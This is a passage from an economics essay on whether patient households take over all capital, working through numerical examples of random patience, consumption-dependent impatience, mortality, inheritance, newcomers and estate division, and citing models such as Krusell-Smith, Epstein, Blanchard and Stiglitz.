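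The theorem implies that if wealth has a thicker upper tail than income, as it seems to almost everywhere, uninsured wage risk cannot be the only force keeping an economy away from the baseline result. Stachurski and Toda list luck in returns, finite lives and discount factors that change over time as alternatives.

### When patience changes at random

Krusell and Smith (1998), in *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy*, let each household's quarterly discount factor move at random between 0.9858, 0.9894 and 0.9930, which correspond to discount rates of about 5.9%, 4.4% and 2.8% a year. They interpreted these changes as a new generation of a family replacing the old one and having different preferences. The model's Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.25 with a single discount factor and 0.82 with three, compared with 0.79 in the data.

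This model produces great inequality, but no fixed group takes over all the wealth. People accumulate wealth while they are patient, and that wealth shrinks when they or their heirs become impatient.

People who expect their patience to change also differ less in how much they spend in the meantime. Suppose a family with logarithmic utility and no wages switches between discount rates of 1% and 5%, staying at each for 25 years on average. If its patience were permanent, it would spend 1% of its wealth a year at the low rate and 5% at the high rate. Because it knows its patience will change, it spends about 2.2% in patient periods and 3.2% in impatient ones. A patient family's fortune then grows only about 1 percentage point a year faster than an impatient family's, instead of 4, and only until one of them switches.

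If each period lasts 200 years on average, the family spends about 1.3% when patient and 4% when impatient. The patient then pull ahead by nearly 3 points a year for centuries, long enough for something close to a takeover. We therefore have to compare how long patience lasts with how long a takeover takes. A one-time survey of people's patience isn't enough for this, because permanent and passing differences look the same in it.

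Stachurski and Toda cite a 2018 proof by Toda that random discount factors can produce a thick upper tail of wealth even without income risk, but the resulting Pareto exponent is highly sensitive to the assumed discount factors. The version of Krusell and Smith's model with changing patience fits the distribution of wealth fairly well. But Carroll and colleagues calculate that its households spend only about 10 cents of an unexpected dollar, well below most estimates, because too many of them have comfortable savings.

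### Judging an actual economy

Unemployment benefits, sick pay, help from relatives and a partner who can work more all partly insure people's incomes. This insurance reduces the precautionary saving that helps keep patient agents from taking over all wealth. The gap that precaution can offset is proportional to the square of the risk to consumption, so insurance that halves the risk cuts that gap by three quarters. A worker who kept savings despite a gap of half a percentage point when facing a 10% risk would run them down to a small reserve if the risk were 5%.

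Generous social insurance can therefore increase the share of capital that patient agents own while reducing everyone else's income risk. If it removed all wage risk in an economy where people cannot borrow, the outcome would be Becker's steady state.

Credit has a similar effect, because people who can borrow in a bad year need less in savings. Miao shows that if debt limits become stricter for everyone, equilibrium interest rates fall and total saving rises. Looser limits do the opposite.

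Uninsured risk also limits how much of those wages people can pledge. A lender who wants to be certain of repayment can count only on the lowest wage the borrower might earn. If that is 40% of the normal wage, the largest safe debt at an interest rate of 3% is about 13 years of normal wages, compared with 33 if the wage were certain. Interest on that debt takes 40% of the wage in a normal year, and the borrower keeps the other 60%. Insuring the wage would raise this limit and so bring the economy closer to complete markets.

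Wage statistics alone can mislead, because much of the year-to-year variation is temporary and even modest savings can absorb it. Lasting losses, such as those from a disability or the disappearance of an occupation, create most of the demand for large savings, so the important measure is how far consumption falls after them.

How people spend windfalls is also evidence of how much they own, but it can make them look poorer than they are. A family whose wealth is tied up in a house or a pension may spend most of a tax rebate even though it owns substantial capital. When Carroll and colleagues fit their model to liquid financial assets instead of total net worth, average spending out of an unexpected dollar rises from about 20 cents to about 40. Estimates of less patient people's capital that use such evidence should therefore count their houses and pensions separately.

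## Check whether impatience changes with wealth

So far, each household has kept the same discount rate as its wealth changed, except for households whose patience changes at random. Suppose instead that people become more impatient as they consume more, which economists call increasing marginal impatience. A patient household then becomes less willing to save as it gets richer, and an impatient one becomes more willing to save as it gets poorer, so both may own capital in the long run. However, the evidence that people behave this way is weak. If they instead become more patient as they get richer, wealth concentrates faster than in the baseline.

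### A discount rate that depends on consumption

In 1968, Hirofumi Uzawa proposed a model in which an agent's discount rate depends on its current consumption. The weight it gives today to wellbeing at a future time t is

weight on time t = exp(−∫₀ᵗ ρ(c(s)) ds)

The integral adds up the discount rates that apply between now and t. A household might have a discount rate of 5% when it consumes 3 units a year and 6% when it consumes 4. It would then give wellbeing ten years away a weight of 0.61 if it consumed 3 units a year throughout, and 0.55 if it consumed 4.

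Lucas and Stokey (1984), in *Optimal growth with many consumers*, use a more general form, called recursive utility:

utility from today on = W(consumption today, utility from tomorrow on)

With a fixed discount factor β, the function W is u(c) + β times the utility from tomorrow on. In general, the discount factor is how much utility today rises when utility from tomorrow on rises by one unit, and it can vary with consumption. Impatience is increasing in Lucas and Stokey's sense if someone who always consumes a lot has a lower discount factor than someone who always consumes a little.

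According to *Recursive Preferences and Balanced Growth* (Farmer and Lahiri, 2003), Lucas and Stokey used such preferences to construct economies in which several different agents keep wealth in the long run, as did Epstein and Hynes in *The Rate of Time Preference and Dynamic Economic Analysis* (1983).

### Why several households can own capital

In Becker's steady state, only one household owns capital, because different fixed discount rates cannot all equal the interest rate. If the discount rate depends on consumption, every household can match the interest rate by consuming the right amount:

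ρ₁(c₁) = ρ₂(c₂) = … = r

Suppose one household has a discount rate of 2% plus 1 percentage point per unit of consumption, and another has 3% plus 1 point per unit. If the interest rate is 5%, then in the steady state the first consumes 3 units and the second consumes 2, so both discount the future at 5%. The first household consumes more because it is more patient at any given level of consumption.

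Each household's wealth depends on its wage. If both earn 1.5 units, the patient household needs 1.5 units of interest income and therefore wealth of 30, while the less patient household needs 0.5 units and wealth of 10. The less patient household consumes two thirds as much as the patient one but owns a third as much.

The outcome also depends on how steeply impatience rises. The consumption of the two households differs by the 1-point gap in their starting discount rates, divided by the rise in the discount rate per unit of consumption. In the table, total income stays at 5 units, of which 3 are wages, and nobody can go into debt. (In a full model, a lower interest rate would go with more capital and higher wages.)

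| Rise in discount rate per unit of consumption | Interest rate | Consumption of the patient household | Consumption of the other household | Other household's share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7.5% | 2.75 | 2.25 | 38% |
| 1 point | 5% | 3 | 2 | 25% |
| 0.75 points | 4.4% | 3.17 | 1.83 | 17% |
| 0.5 points | 3.75% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0% |
| 0.25 points | 2.9% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0% |

Increasing impatience therefore doesn't prevent a takeover of capital if the increase is too small. A household will save and end up owning some capital if its discount rate, when it consumes exactly its wage, is below the interest rate. In the second row, this discount rate is 4.5%, below the interest rate of 5%. In the last row, it is about 3.4%, above the interest rate of 2.9%, so the household ends up owning no capital, like Becker's impatient households. If it could borrow freely, it would go into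 debt and consume only 0.5 units.

It also matters whether the most patient agent becomes more impatient as it gets richer. If its discount rate stays fixed and low, it can take over all the capital even if everyone else becomes more impatient with wealth. Suppose a foundation's charter fixes its discount rate at 4%. The foundation keeps accumulating capital until the interest rate falls to 4%. The less patient household in the example discounts at 4.5% even when it lives on its wage alone, so it sells all its capital.

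### How wealth returns to its steady state

If the patient household in the example receives a windfall that would let it consume 3.5 units every year, its discount rate rises to 5.5%, above the interest rate. It therefore spends more than its income until its consumption falls back to 3 units. If it loses money and can afford only 2.5 units, its discount rate falls to 4.5% and it rebuilds its wealth.

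*A Simple Dynamic General Equilibrium Model* (Epstein, 1987) gives a formula for how fast this happens. If the interest rate stays at 5% and the household is as willing to shift spending between years as one with logarithmic utility, it spends about 7.1 pence of an extra pound in the first year. Interest covers five pence of that, so the extra wealth shrinks by 2.1% a year and halves in about 33 years. The less patient household takes about 45 years to lose half of its extra wealth.

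The steady state in Epstein's model does not depend on who starts out rich, so the effects of a one-time redistribution of wealth fade over a few generations. In an economy where everyone has the same fixed discount rate, those effects can last forever. To change the distribution permanently in Epstein's model, a government would have to change something that affects the steady state, such as wages or taxes.

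Epstein proves convergence to the steady state only for an economy that starts close to it. Lucas and Stokey prove convergence from any starting point, but for two people who trade a good that nobody can store or produce. An economy can be stable even without diminishing returns to capital. In an example by Epstein and Hynes, impatience rises enough to stop wealth from growing.

### What happens if the rich are more patient

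Irving Fisher suggested in 1930 that poverty makes people impatient, so that discount rates fall as people get richer. Suppose two identical households each have a discount rate of 7.5% minus 1 point per unit of consumption. At an interest rate of 5%, both can consume 2.5 units forever. But if one gets slightly lucky and consumes 2.6 units while the other consumes 2.4, their discount rates become 4.9% and 5.1%. The luckier household then saves while the other spends, and by the time they consume 3.5 and 1.5 units, the gap between their discount rates has grown from 0.2 to 2 points. In the baseline, that gap determines how fast fortunes diverge, so here they diverge faster and faster.

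Initial wealth can then matter more than innate patience. A rich family that is impatient by nature may discount the future less than a poor family that is patient by nature, and so stay richer permanently.

Epstein shows that his steady state is unstable if at least two households become more patient as their consumption rises. It can still be stable with one such household if the others' impatience rises strongly enough with their consumption.

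*Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, by Hayashi (2020), objects that these models let patience change too quickly. If the discount rate depends only on current consumption, a poor family that splurges for a month is as patient as a rich one during that month. Hayashi instead treats patience as a kind of capital that families build up by spending on it, for example through education, and that decays if they neglect it. Families that start with enough patience and wealth invest in both and keep getting richer, while the rest stop investing in patience and eventually lose everything. The result is two classes, as in Ramsey, except that families can end up in the losing class because they could not afford to become patient. Hayashi finds the same instability when returns to capital diminish slowly enough.

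*Endogenous Discounting and Economic Dynamics* (Borissov, Bosi and colleagues, 2025) lets the discount factor depend on both consumption and the capital stock. It also fixes a problem with Uzawa's approach. When consumption affects the discount rate, adding the same constant to wellbeing in every year can change an agent's choices, although it shouldn't. A household that counts every year's wellbeing as negative may even want to become more impatient, because that gives future losses less weight. The paper avoids this by making the weights on all periods add up to one.

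In their model, capital either rises or falls along the whole path, and its long-run level depends on its initial level. In several examples, capital settles at a positive level only if the initial stock exceeds a critical value, and otherwise it shrinks toward zero. This optimal growth model has a single plan for the whole economy, so it doesn't describe how capital would be divided among different owners. But it does show that poverty traps are possible for a broad range of parameter values when patience can vary.

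### Why economic growth breaks the mechanism

In the worked example, total consumption stays the same. If it instead grows by 2% a year, it quadruples in 70 years, from 5 units to 20. The two households' discount rates are still equal only when their consumption differs by exactly 1 unit, so they consume 10.5 and 9.5 units. Both now discount the future at 12.5%, and the interest rate has to be at least that high. After another 70 years of growth, they would discount at more than 40%.

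Farmer and Lahiri point out that growth rates, income shares and ratios of capital to output in the industrialized economies have been roughly constant over long periods. The return to capital equals capital's share of income divided by the ratio of capital to output, so it cannot have multiplied as people became richer.

If impatience stops rising above some level of consumption, growth eventually carries everyone past that level, and discount rates are fixed from then on. If those rates differ between households, the most patient one still takes over all the wealth.

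Farmer and Lahiri prove more generally that an economy can grow at a steady rate with constant proportions only if an agent's discount rate does not depend on its level of consumption. Either such growth is impossible or everyone has the same constant discount rate, in which case the distribution of wealth depends on people's initial wealth.

The proposed solution is to make each household's impatience depend on its consumption relative to the average. In the example, the discount rates could be 2% and 3%, plus 2.5 percentage points times the ratio of the household's consumption to the average. The patient household then consumes 1.2 times the average and the other 0.8 times, and both discount at 5% however rich the economy becomes. The interest rate is above 5% because the economy is growing, but it no longer rises over time.

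Farmer and Lahiri apply this to countries whose residents compare themselves with the rest of the world. A relatively poor country saves more, grows faster than the world average and slows down as it catches up. For this example, they prove that a country near its long-run position returns to it, but they have no general proof of convergence.

To test for this mechanism in an actual economy, one should check whether a family becomes more impatient as it becomes richer relative to others, and whom it compares itself with. Whether whole countries become more impatient as they develop is weak evidence about the mechanism. If very rich families compare themselves only with one another, they may all get richer together without any of them becoming less patient.

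### Increasing impatience can raise inequality

Impatience that increases with wealth does not always make wealth more equal, even if it keeps several types of household wealthy. *Distributional effects of endogenous discounting* (Hashimzade, Kirsanov and Kirsanova, 2023) adds this kind of impatience to a model with uninsurable income risk. Households in the model have identical preferences, switch at random between a low income and one twice as high, and can borrow up to one year of average income. Their discount rate averages 5% and can vary by at most half a percentage point in either direction.

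Replacing a fixed discount rate of 5% with one that varies raises the interest rate from 3.52% to 3.92% and the standard deviation of wealth by 12%. The share of households in debt rises from 55% to 57%, and the share with more than a year's average income in savings rises from 7.5% to 9.3%.

Households with small savings cause this. They consume more than average, which makes them more impatient than before, so they lend less and the interest rate rises. Debtors then have to borrow more to pay their interest, while large savers earn more on their wealth. Together, these effects outweigh the greater patience of the poor and the greater impatience of the rich.

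Nobody in the model is more patient by nature than anyone else, and income risk prevents a takeover in both versions, so this result doesn't show that increasing impatience helps patient agents take over. The model also has no capital, so every loan is someone else's debt and total wealth is zero. In an economy with capital, a fall in lending would partly show up as a smaller capital stock instead of a heavier burden on debtors.

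### Is the assumption plausible?

*On decreasing impatience* calls increasing impatience "empirically-unjustified" and one of the most controversial assumptions in this literature. The assumption is popular in large part because it is mathematically convenient. Epstein notes that stability is the only apparent justification given for it by Uzawa and by Lucas and Stokey, and *On decreasing impatience* shows that, under certain conditions, an agent whose impatience falls has no best plan. These are good reasons for a theorist to avoid assuming decreasing impatience, but they are not evidence of how people's impatience changes with wealth.

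The evidence seems to point the other way, with impatience falling as wealth rises. In *Do the Rich Save More?* (2004), Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes found that American households with higher lifetime incomes save a larger fraction of their income. Hayashi cites several studies that link patience to wealth or social status. In experiments, people usually demand proportionally less compensation for waiting for a large sum than for a small one.

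Defenders of the assumption have reasonable replies to all three. High saving rates do not require a low discount rate. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, a household must save 2% of its wealth each year to keep its share of total wealth constant. At an interest rate of 5%, a household whose wealth is ten times its wage has to save 13% of its income to do so, while one whose wealth equals one year's wage needs to save only 2%. The richer household saves a much larger fraction of its income, although neither household's share of wealth is changing. Dynan and colleagues doubted that differences in patience explain their findings and thought that precautionary saving and bequests explained them better.

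Patience and wealth may be linked because patient people become rich, rather than because wealth makes people patient, and Hayashi acknowledges that the direction of cause and effect is unclear. But this possibility does not fully defend the assumption that impatience increases with wealth. In the steady state of a model with that assumption, everyone who owns capital has the same discount rate, and only people with no wealth can have a higher one. If very rich families are clearly more patient than moderately rich ones, either the economy is still far from its steady state or the assumption is wrong.

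The experiments with large and small sums support the weakest of the three objections. They compare different payments to the same person, whose wealth hardly changes, so they don't show how becoming rich affects people's patience.

Epstein defends the assumption on the grounds that someone who expects to consume more in the future plausibly gives more weight to consumption today. Milton Friedman had argued that the case for impatience falling with consumption is no stronger than the case for it rising. Epstein replies that Friedman raised present and future consumption together, which makes the effect on patience unclear, while raising only future consumption gives a clearer answer.

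Epstein also connects increasing impatience with attitudes to risk. Suppose one gamble uses a coin toss to give someone either two good years or two bad years, and a second uses a coin toss to decide the order of one good year and one bad year. In his class of preferences, increasing impatience is equivalent to preferring the second gamble. Hashimzade and colleagues cite two experimental studies that report this preference. But they know of no direct evidence for increasing impatience, and people could prefer the second gamble for reasons unrelated to patience.

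It seems unwise to rely on impatience rising with wealth to prevent a takeover. The best evidence would come from following the same families as their relative wealth changes, for instance after lottery wins or unexpected inheritances. If they spend the money gradually over decades, rising impatience could be the reason, but it could also be a fixed discount rate above the interest rate or the approach of old age.

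### When people value wealth for itself

Several types of household can also stay wealthy if people enjoy owning wealth, perhaps because it brings status or power. Suppose a household's wellbeing each year is

ln(consumption) + γ · ln(wealth)

If γ is 0.1, the household values a 1% rise in wealth a tenth as much as a 1% rise in consumption. In a steady state without growth, it holds wealth up to the point where

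ρ − r = γ · consumption ÷ wealth

The left side is the loss from waiting for the money, minus interest, and the right side is the pleasure of owning it in the meantime. An interest rate of 3% and a γ of 0.1 give the following holdings.

| Discount rate | Wealth, in years of wages |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | 50 |
| 4% | 14 |
| 5% | 5.9 |
| 6% | 3.7 |
| 8% | 2.1 |

Everyone ends up with some wealth, even though wages are certain and discount rates are fixed. The formula also holds when the economy grows, because it depends only on the ratio of consumption to wealth. But wealth is still very unequal, and a patient agent who doesn't value wealth for its own sake and has a discount rate of 3% could own whatever capital the others don't want.

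Whether love of wealth limits concentration depends on how quickly it fades as households get richer. In the example, as a household with a wage gets richer, the pleasure of owning another pound falls relative to the pleasure of spending one. Suppose instead that doubling a household's wealth cuts the pleasure of owning another pound by only 30%, while doubling its consumption still halves the pleasure of spending another pound. Beyond some level of wealth, owning more then becomes increasingly attractive relative to spending, and the household behaves as if it were growing more patient.

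If people differ in how much they love wealth, the most patient may not be the richest. At an interest rate of 3%, a household with a discount rate of 6% and a γ of 0.9 would hold 300 years of wages, six times as much as the household in the table with a discount rate of 3.5%. Someone who looked only at how much the two save would probably think the first household was more patient.

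## Check whether owners die and newcomers arrive

Households in the baseline live forever, but real owners die and people keep entering the economy with no wealth. Death limits a takeover only if patient owners' wealth passes to people who are less patient. Newcomers without wealth can limit it even if nobody dies. In both cases, the effect depends on how fast new owners or entrants dilute the patient group's share of wealth, compared with how fast saving increases it.

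### How the chance of death affects saving

In 1965, Menahem Yaari worked out how people should save if they don't know how long they will live. Someone who cares nothing about what happens after their death has two reasons to discount next year's wellbeing: it comes later, and they may not be alive to enjoy it. In 1985, Olivier Blanchard simplified the problem by giving everyone the same constant chance of death. *The Blanchard (1985) Model of Perpetual Youth*, a set of lecture notes, explains that in his model someone who has lived a thousand years is no more likely to die next year than someone born yesterday. If d is the yearly chance of death, then

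effective discount rate = ρ + d

A person with a ρ of 1% and a 2% chance of death saves like an immortal agent with a discount rate of 3%. But if everyone faces that same 2% chance, every discount rate rises by 2 points and the gaps between them stay the same, so patient people still gain wealth relative to others as fast as before while they live.

What happens to their wealth afterwards depends on annuities. An annuity is a contract in which an insurer pays a saver extra for as long as they live and keeps the money when they die. If 2% of its customers die each year, the insurer can pay the survivors 2 points more than the interest rate. In Blanchard's model everybody saves this way, so nobody leaves an estate and all newborns start with only their future wages. With logarithmic utility and a constant wage w, the average wealth of people with a discount rate of ρ settles at

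average wealth = w/(r + d) · (r − ρ)/(d + ρ − r)

At an interest rate of 4% and a death rate of 2%, people with a discount rate of 3% hold about 17 years of wages on average, and those with a discount rate of 3.5% hold between 5 and 6 years. Both groups own capital, which could not happen in Becker's steady state. A group with a discount rate of 2% or less would accumulate wealth faster than its members died, and its wealth would grow until the interest rate fell. The interest rate therefore settles between the lowest discount rate and the sum of that rate and the death rate. Anyone whose discount rate is below the interest rate owns some capital.

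### When a family acts like an immortal agent

Few people put all their savings into annuities, and many care about their heirs. Robert Barro argued in 1974 that parents who care about their children's wellbeing indirectly care about all later generations, because the children care about their own children. If each generation values its heirs' wellbeing as much as its own and all generations share one discount rate, the family saves like a single immortal agent, and the baseline result still applies.

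Parents may also care about their heirs only partly. Suppose each generation gives its heirs' wellbeing a fraction α of the weight it gives its own. With logarithmic utility,

effective discount rate = ρ + (1 − α) · d

Two families might both have a ρ of 1% and a death rate of 2%. If one cares fully about its heirs and the other doesn't care about them at all, the first spends 1% of its wealth a year and the second spends 3%, so the second family's fortune falls behind by 2 percentage points a year. A survey of how the families feel about waiting for money would find no difference, because they are equally patient about their own lives. Anyone judging whether patient families will take over all wealth therefore has to count concern for heirs as part of patience.

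Barro's argument also requires each generation to leave a bequest. Parents who expect their children to be much richer than themselves might want to leave them a debt, which the law usually prevents. These parents leave nothing, and the family stops acting like a single immortal agent. This is a good objection to treating average families as immortal, but it is weaker for very rich and patient families, who nearly always have something to leave.

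*Is Everything Neutral?* objects more broadly that the world is "not even approximately dynastic." Families are linked in networks, so each person may belong to several dynasties. When two people marry, for example, both sets of parents care about the same grandchildren. If everyone were as altruistic as Barro supposed, these links would connect so many people that families would undo any redistribution by adjusting their gifts to one another, and even taxes and prices would have no effect, which is plainly false. The argument rules out an economy made up entirely of such families, but a few could still exist, and they would be enough for a takeover if they were the most patient agents.

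### How much the patient own when heirs differ

Suppose patient owners' wealth grows 2 points a year faster than impatient owners' wealth, 2% of owners die each year, and their estates pass to newborns. Half of the newborns are patient, whoever their parents were. If s is the share of wealth that patient people own, then

yearly change in s = g · s · (1 − s) + d · (π − s)

Here g is the patient group's growth advantage, d is the death rate, and π is the fraction of estates that goes to patient heirs. The g term is what patient agents gain by saving more, and the d term is what they gain or lose when owners die.

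The patient group's share of wealth settles at about 71%, where saving adds 0.41 percentage points a year. Each year, patient owners who die leave 1.41% of all wealth, half of which goes to impatient heirs. Impatient owners who die leave 0.59%, half of which goes to patient heirs. The patient group therefore loses a net 0.41 points a year through inheritance, which offsets its gain from saving. If only 0.2% of owners die each year, the group loses much less at any given share, and its share settles at about 95%.

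The table shows where the share settles for other values, with the growth advantage still at 2 points.

| Yearly death rate | Half of heirs are patient | 1 in 10 heirs is patient | 1 in 100 heirs is patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 62% | 17% | 2% |
| 2% | 71% | 32% | 10% |
| 1% | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| 0.2% | 95% | 91% | 90% |

If patient heirs are very rare, patient people's share of wealth depends mainly on whether their growth advantage exceeds the death rate. If it does, they can own most of the wealth even though almost nobody is born patient; otherwise, they own only a small share.

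If heirs tend to be as patient as their parents, the effect is the same as if owners lived longer. Suppose that nine heirs in ten are exactly as patient as the previous owner and the tenth is patient or impatient at random. Only a tenth of deaths can then move wealth between the patient and the impatient, so a death rate of 2% has the same effect as a rate of 0.2% when every heir's patience is random, and the patient own 95% of the wealth. The number to compare with the growth advantage is therefore the death rate multiplied by the chance that an heir's patience is unrelated to the previous owner's.

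Assuming a constant death rate somewhat exaggerates the patient share. At 2% a year, people own their wealth for 50 years on average, but more than one in eight own it for over a century, which is long enough for a small growth advantage to produce an enormous fortune. If everyone owned their wealth for exactly 50 years, the patient share would average about 62% instead of 71%.

Leaving out wages has the opposite effect. An impatient heir with a secure wage spends an inheritance faster than one who has to live on it, so with wages included, the patient would probably own more of the capital than the table shows.

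The example also assumes that owners ignore their heirs. If owners care about heirs whose patience they can't predict, patient and impatient owners differ less in their spending, as they do in families whose patience changes at random. The patient owners' growth advantage then shrinks.

As in Krusell and Smith's model, no fixed set of families takes over, even if patient people as a group own 95% of all wealth.

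### A model in which heirs draw a new discount factor

Andolfatto and Redekop build this idea into a full model with production and wages, in which people also choose how much to work. Everyone faces the same chance of death. Each heir inherits the family fortune but draws a new discount factor from a fixed distribution, independent of the parent's. Owners don't value their heirs' welfare, so they leave estates only because they die before spending everything.

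With constant wages and a constant interest rate, a person adds to their capital only if

β ≥ 1 / [(1 + r)(1 − d)]

where r is the return after wear on the capital. At an interest rate of 4% and a death rate of 2%, this requires a discount rate below about 1.9%. An immortal agent with a discount rate of 3% would accumulate, but a mortal one with the same discount rate runs down its wealth. Patient people who live long enough eventually stop working and live on their investments while still accumulating. Impatient people who live long enough spend everything and live on their wages.

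Andolfatto and Redekop prove that, when wages and interest rates are fixed, the economy converges to a single stationary distribution of wealth from any starting point, provided that some people are patient enough to accumulate wealth and others are not. They also prove that a steady state exists when wages and interest rates can change, but they need a further assumption about how people respond to wages and interest rates to show that there is only one. They conjecture that the economy converges to this steady state, and their simulations support this. They cap individual wealth for technical reasons, although they attribute the limits on accumulation to death.

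They prefer this explanation to increasing impatience because they see no tendency for people to accumulate less as they grow wealthier. But they believe their model could reproduce any distribution of wealth if they chose the right distribution of patience. Matching the distribution of wealth is therefore no evidence for the model. Its predictions about how wealth and work change with age would be a better test, because changing the distribution of patience can't make the model fit every pattern of wealth and work by age.

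In this model, a lower death rate has the same effect as making everyone more patient. In the computations, greater patience raises capital and wages and lowers the return on capital. The poorest and least patient people, who live on wages, gain the most. Longer lives may therefore raise most people's incomes while also letting patient owners hold a larger share of wealth, as in the table.

### Newcomers who start without wealth

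New owners can appear even if nobody dies. In *Overlapping Families of Infinitely-Lived Agents*, Philippe Weil (1989) describes an economy in which every family lives forever but new families keep arriving. Existing families leave the new ones nothing and don't plan for them. These newcomers might be immigrants without assets or young people whose parents leave them nothing. Children who share in a family fortune don't count as newcomers, because their family has already planned for them.

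Bouché and Pakhnin add differences in patience to an economy with such newcomers. They prove that if capital and labor are substitutes in production and the utility function has a constant θ, the economy has exactly one stationary equilibrium in per-person terms. In that equilibrium, either only the most patient people own capital, or less patient people own some too.

In a simple version with logarithmic utility, constant wages and no borrowing, less patient people own capital if the interest rate is above their discount rate. Whether any of them do depends on how much capital the most patient people would hold if the interest rate equaled the second-lowest discount rate. If they would hold at least as much as firms want to use at that rate, they own all the capital. Otherwise, the interest rate must rise above the second-lowest discount rate to attract more savings, and less patient people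 start to save too.

Suppose the population grows by 1% a year through newcomers, the most patient people have a discount rate of 3%, and everyone else has one of 3.5%. At an interest rate of 3.5%, the patient would hold an average of about 29 years of wages each. If capital earns a third of output and 5% of it wears out each year, firms would want capital worth about 5.9 years of wages per person. The patient could supply all of this only if they made up at least 21% of the population. If they make up 10%, the interest rate settles at about 3.6%, and everyone else owns 35% of the capital.

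If the two lowest discount rates differed by 1 percentage point or more, the most patient people would own everything, however few they were. At an interest rate equal to the second-lowest discount rate, each patient family's wealth would grow at least as fast as the population, so newcomers could not dilute the patient group's share. With logarithmic utility, less patient people can remain among the owners only if the yearly arrival rate of newcomers exceeds the gap between the two discount rates.

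Bouché and Pakhnin show that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can each move the economy from the outcome where the most patient own everything to the one where others own capital too. Judging by the simple version, each can do this by pushing the interest rate above the second-lowest discount rate. Public debt gives savers something to hold besides capital, a tax on wages leaves them less to save, and a subsidy raises the return on capital.

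If a quarter of the population in the example were patient, they would hold about 7.1 years of wages per person at an interest rate of 3.5%, more than firms need. A public debt equal to one year's output would raise the savings needed to about 7.4 years of wages per person, so less patient people would begin to own capital. This might not make them better off, because they may also pay the taxes that service the debt.

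### How much inheritance is intended

How well a fortune survives its owner depends on why people leave estates. Accidental bequests are savings that people meant to use but died before spending. People who save only for themselves discount the future at ρ + d, so their fortunes shrink faster than those of families that care about their heirs. Better annuities or insurance against the cost of old age would reduce these estates further.

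Other parents enjoy giving for its own sake, whatever their heirs need. This motive resembles the love of wealth for itself, and it can preserve a fortune even if the parents expect their heirs to waste it. Only altruistic bequests, which depend on how much the heirs will benefit, produce Barro's immortal family. An altruistic parent would leave less to children who had become rich by other means.

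Much ordinary inheritance probably comes from accidental bequests. Wojciech Kopczuk and Joseph Lupton estimated in 2007 that about three quarters of elderly single households in the United States want to leave a bequest. They expected elderly single households overall to leave about four fifths of their wealth, but attributed only about half of that amount to a wish to leave a bequest.

The largest estates seem to be left more deliberately. In a 2004 model of parents and children, Mariacristina De Nardi found that such estates arise only when parents leave bequests voluntarily, not just by accident. Arrondel and Masson (2003), who classify the saving motives of French households, add that some large fortunes seem to come from a desire for power, status or immortality. So measuring the average family's bequest motive may reveal little about the families that would carry out a takeover.

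*How Important is Discount Rate Heterogeneity for Wealth Inequality?* (2005) infers how much people differ in patience from the way wealth inequality changes with age, then calculates the effect of those differences on inequality in a model of people's working lives and retirement. Differences in patience raise the Gini coefficient of wealth by 0.06 to 0.11 and the share of the richest 1% by 3 to 13 percentage points. The larger increases occur when altruistic bequests are large and heirs tend to be as patient as their parents. Even a rise of 0.11 in the Gini coefficient is much smaller than the rise in Krusell and Smith's model, where households live forever.

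### Judging an actual economy

There is little evidence on whether heirs share their parents' patience. *The Intergenerational Transmission of Time Preferences* (Kampel 2026), a master's thesis that compares the patience of parents and children, notes that little is known about how people become patient. Parents may also teach patience. *The Impact of Growth on the Transmission of Patience* (2022) finds, in data on countries and individuals, that economic growth increases parents' effort to do so. If that effort succeeds, patient families keep their fortunes longer in fast-growing economies, but children in other families would also become more patient if their parents tried as hard.

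Patience also has to pass from parent to child for as long as a takeover takes. If each heir has a 90% chance of being exactly as patient as the previous owner, the chance that all nine heirs in a row are is only 39%. A trust can keep spending low even if the heirs are impatient, in which case the patience of whoever wrote its rules matters more than theirs. Dividing an estate among several heirs can break up a fortune even when every heir is patient.

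Death also doesn't stop owners that never die from taking over. Suppose a foundation enters the 71% economy with the same discount rate as the patient people there, who ignore their heirs. Its effective discount rate is 2 points lower than theirs because it doesn't die, so its wealth grows about 2.6 points a year faster than everyone else's combined. If it started with 0.1% of all wealth, it would own half after about 270 years.

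## Check how estates are divided and who inherits

Dividing estates among heirs reduces the share of capital that patient families own together only if some of the wealth goes to less patient people. Otherwise, patient families can still take over, even though each heir owns less than the parent did and individuals become more equal.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Wealth per heir grows over a generation only if the fortune multiplies by more than the number of heirs. A fortune that grows by 3% a year for 30 years multiplies by 2.43. If three heirs divide it equally, each gets 0.81 of the original. For each to get as much as the parent had, the fortune would have to grow by 3.7% a year.

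If the economy grows by 2% a year, it multiplies by 1.81 over the same period. Each heir's share of the economy is then only 45% as large as the parent's, but the family's total share has risen by a third. After five generations, the family's share has more than quadrupled, although each of the 243 heirs has a share less than 2% as large as the founder's.

This is why the formula for the speed of a takeover contains discount rates but not the number of heirs. Someone who looks only for large individual fortunes could miss a takeover by thousands of moderately rich relatives.

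### Equal division and primogeniture

In 1969, Joseph Stiglitz showed how equal division can make fortunes converge. Families in his model save a fixed fraction s of their income, earn the same wage w and divide their estates equally among their children. Stiglitz (2017), in *Wealth and Income Inequality in the Twenty-First Century*, restates the result. If k is a family's wealth per person and n is the growth rate of the population, then

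growth rate of k = s · w/k + s · r − n

The first term is large for a family with little wealth and close to zero for a very rich one, so poorer families catch up. If s · r is less than n, large fortunes shrink per person, and everyone eventually owns the same amount. If technology also raises wages, large fortunes shrink relative to wages only when s · r is less than g, the growth rate of the whole economy.

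Suppose the interest rate is 5%, the economy grows by 3% and everyone saves 20% of their income. A fortune worth 100 years of wages shrinks by 1.8% a year relative to wages, while one worth 5 years grows by 2%. Both end up at 10 years of wages.

Stiglitz uses this condition to dispute Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth concentrates when the return on capital (r) exceeds economic growth (g). Owners consume part of their returns, so g should be compared with s · r, where s is the owners' saving rate. Stiglitz puts the average saving rate at the very top at one third or less. With 3% growth, returns would then have to exceed 9% for large fortunes to outgrow the economy.

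This is a good reply to Piketty, but it doesn't rule out a takeover by patient families, because everyone in the model saves the same fraction of income. In the example, a family's wealth would level off at 40 years of wages instead of 10 if it saved 40% of its income, and would never level off if it saved 60%. The most patient families in the baseline save whatever fraction keeps their wealth growing as fast as the economy. The average saving rate of the rich is weak evidence of how much these few families save.

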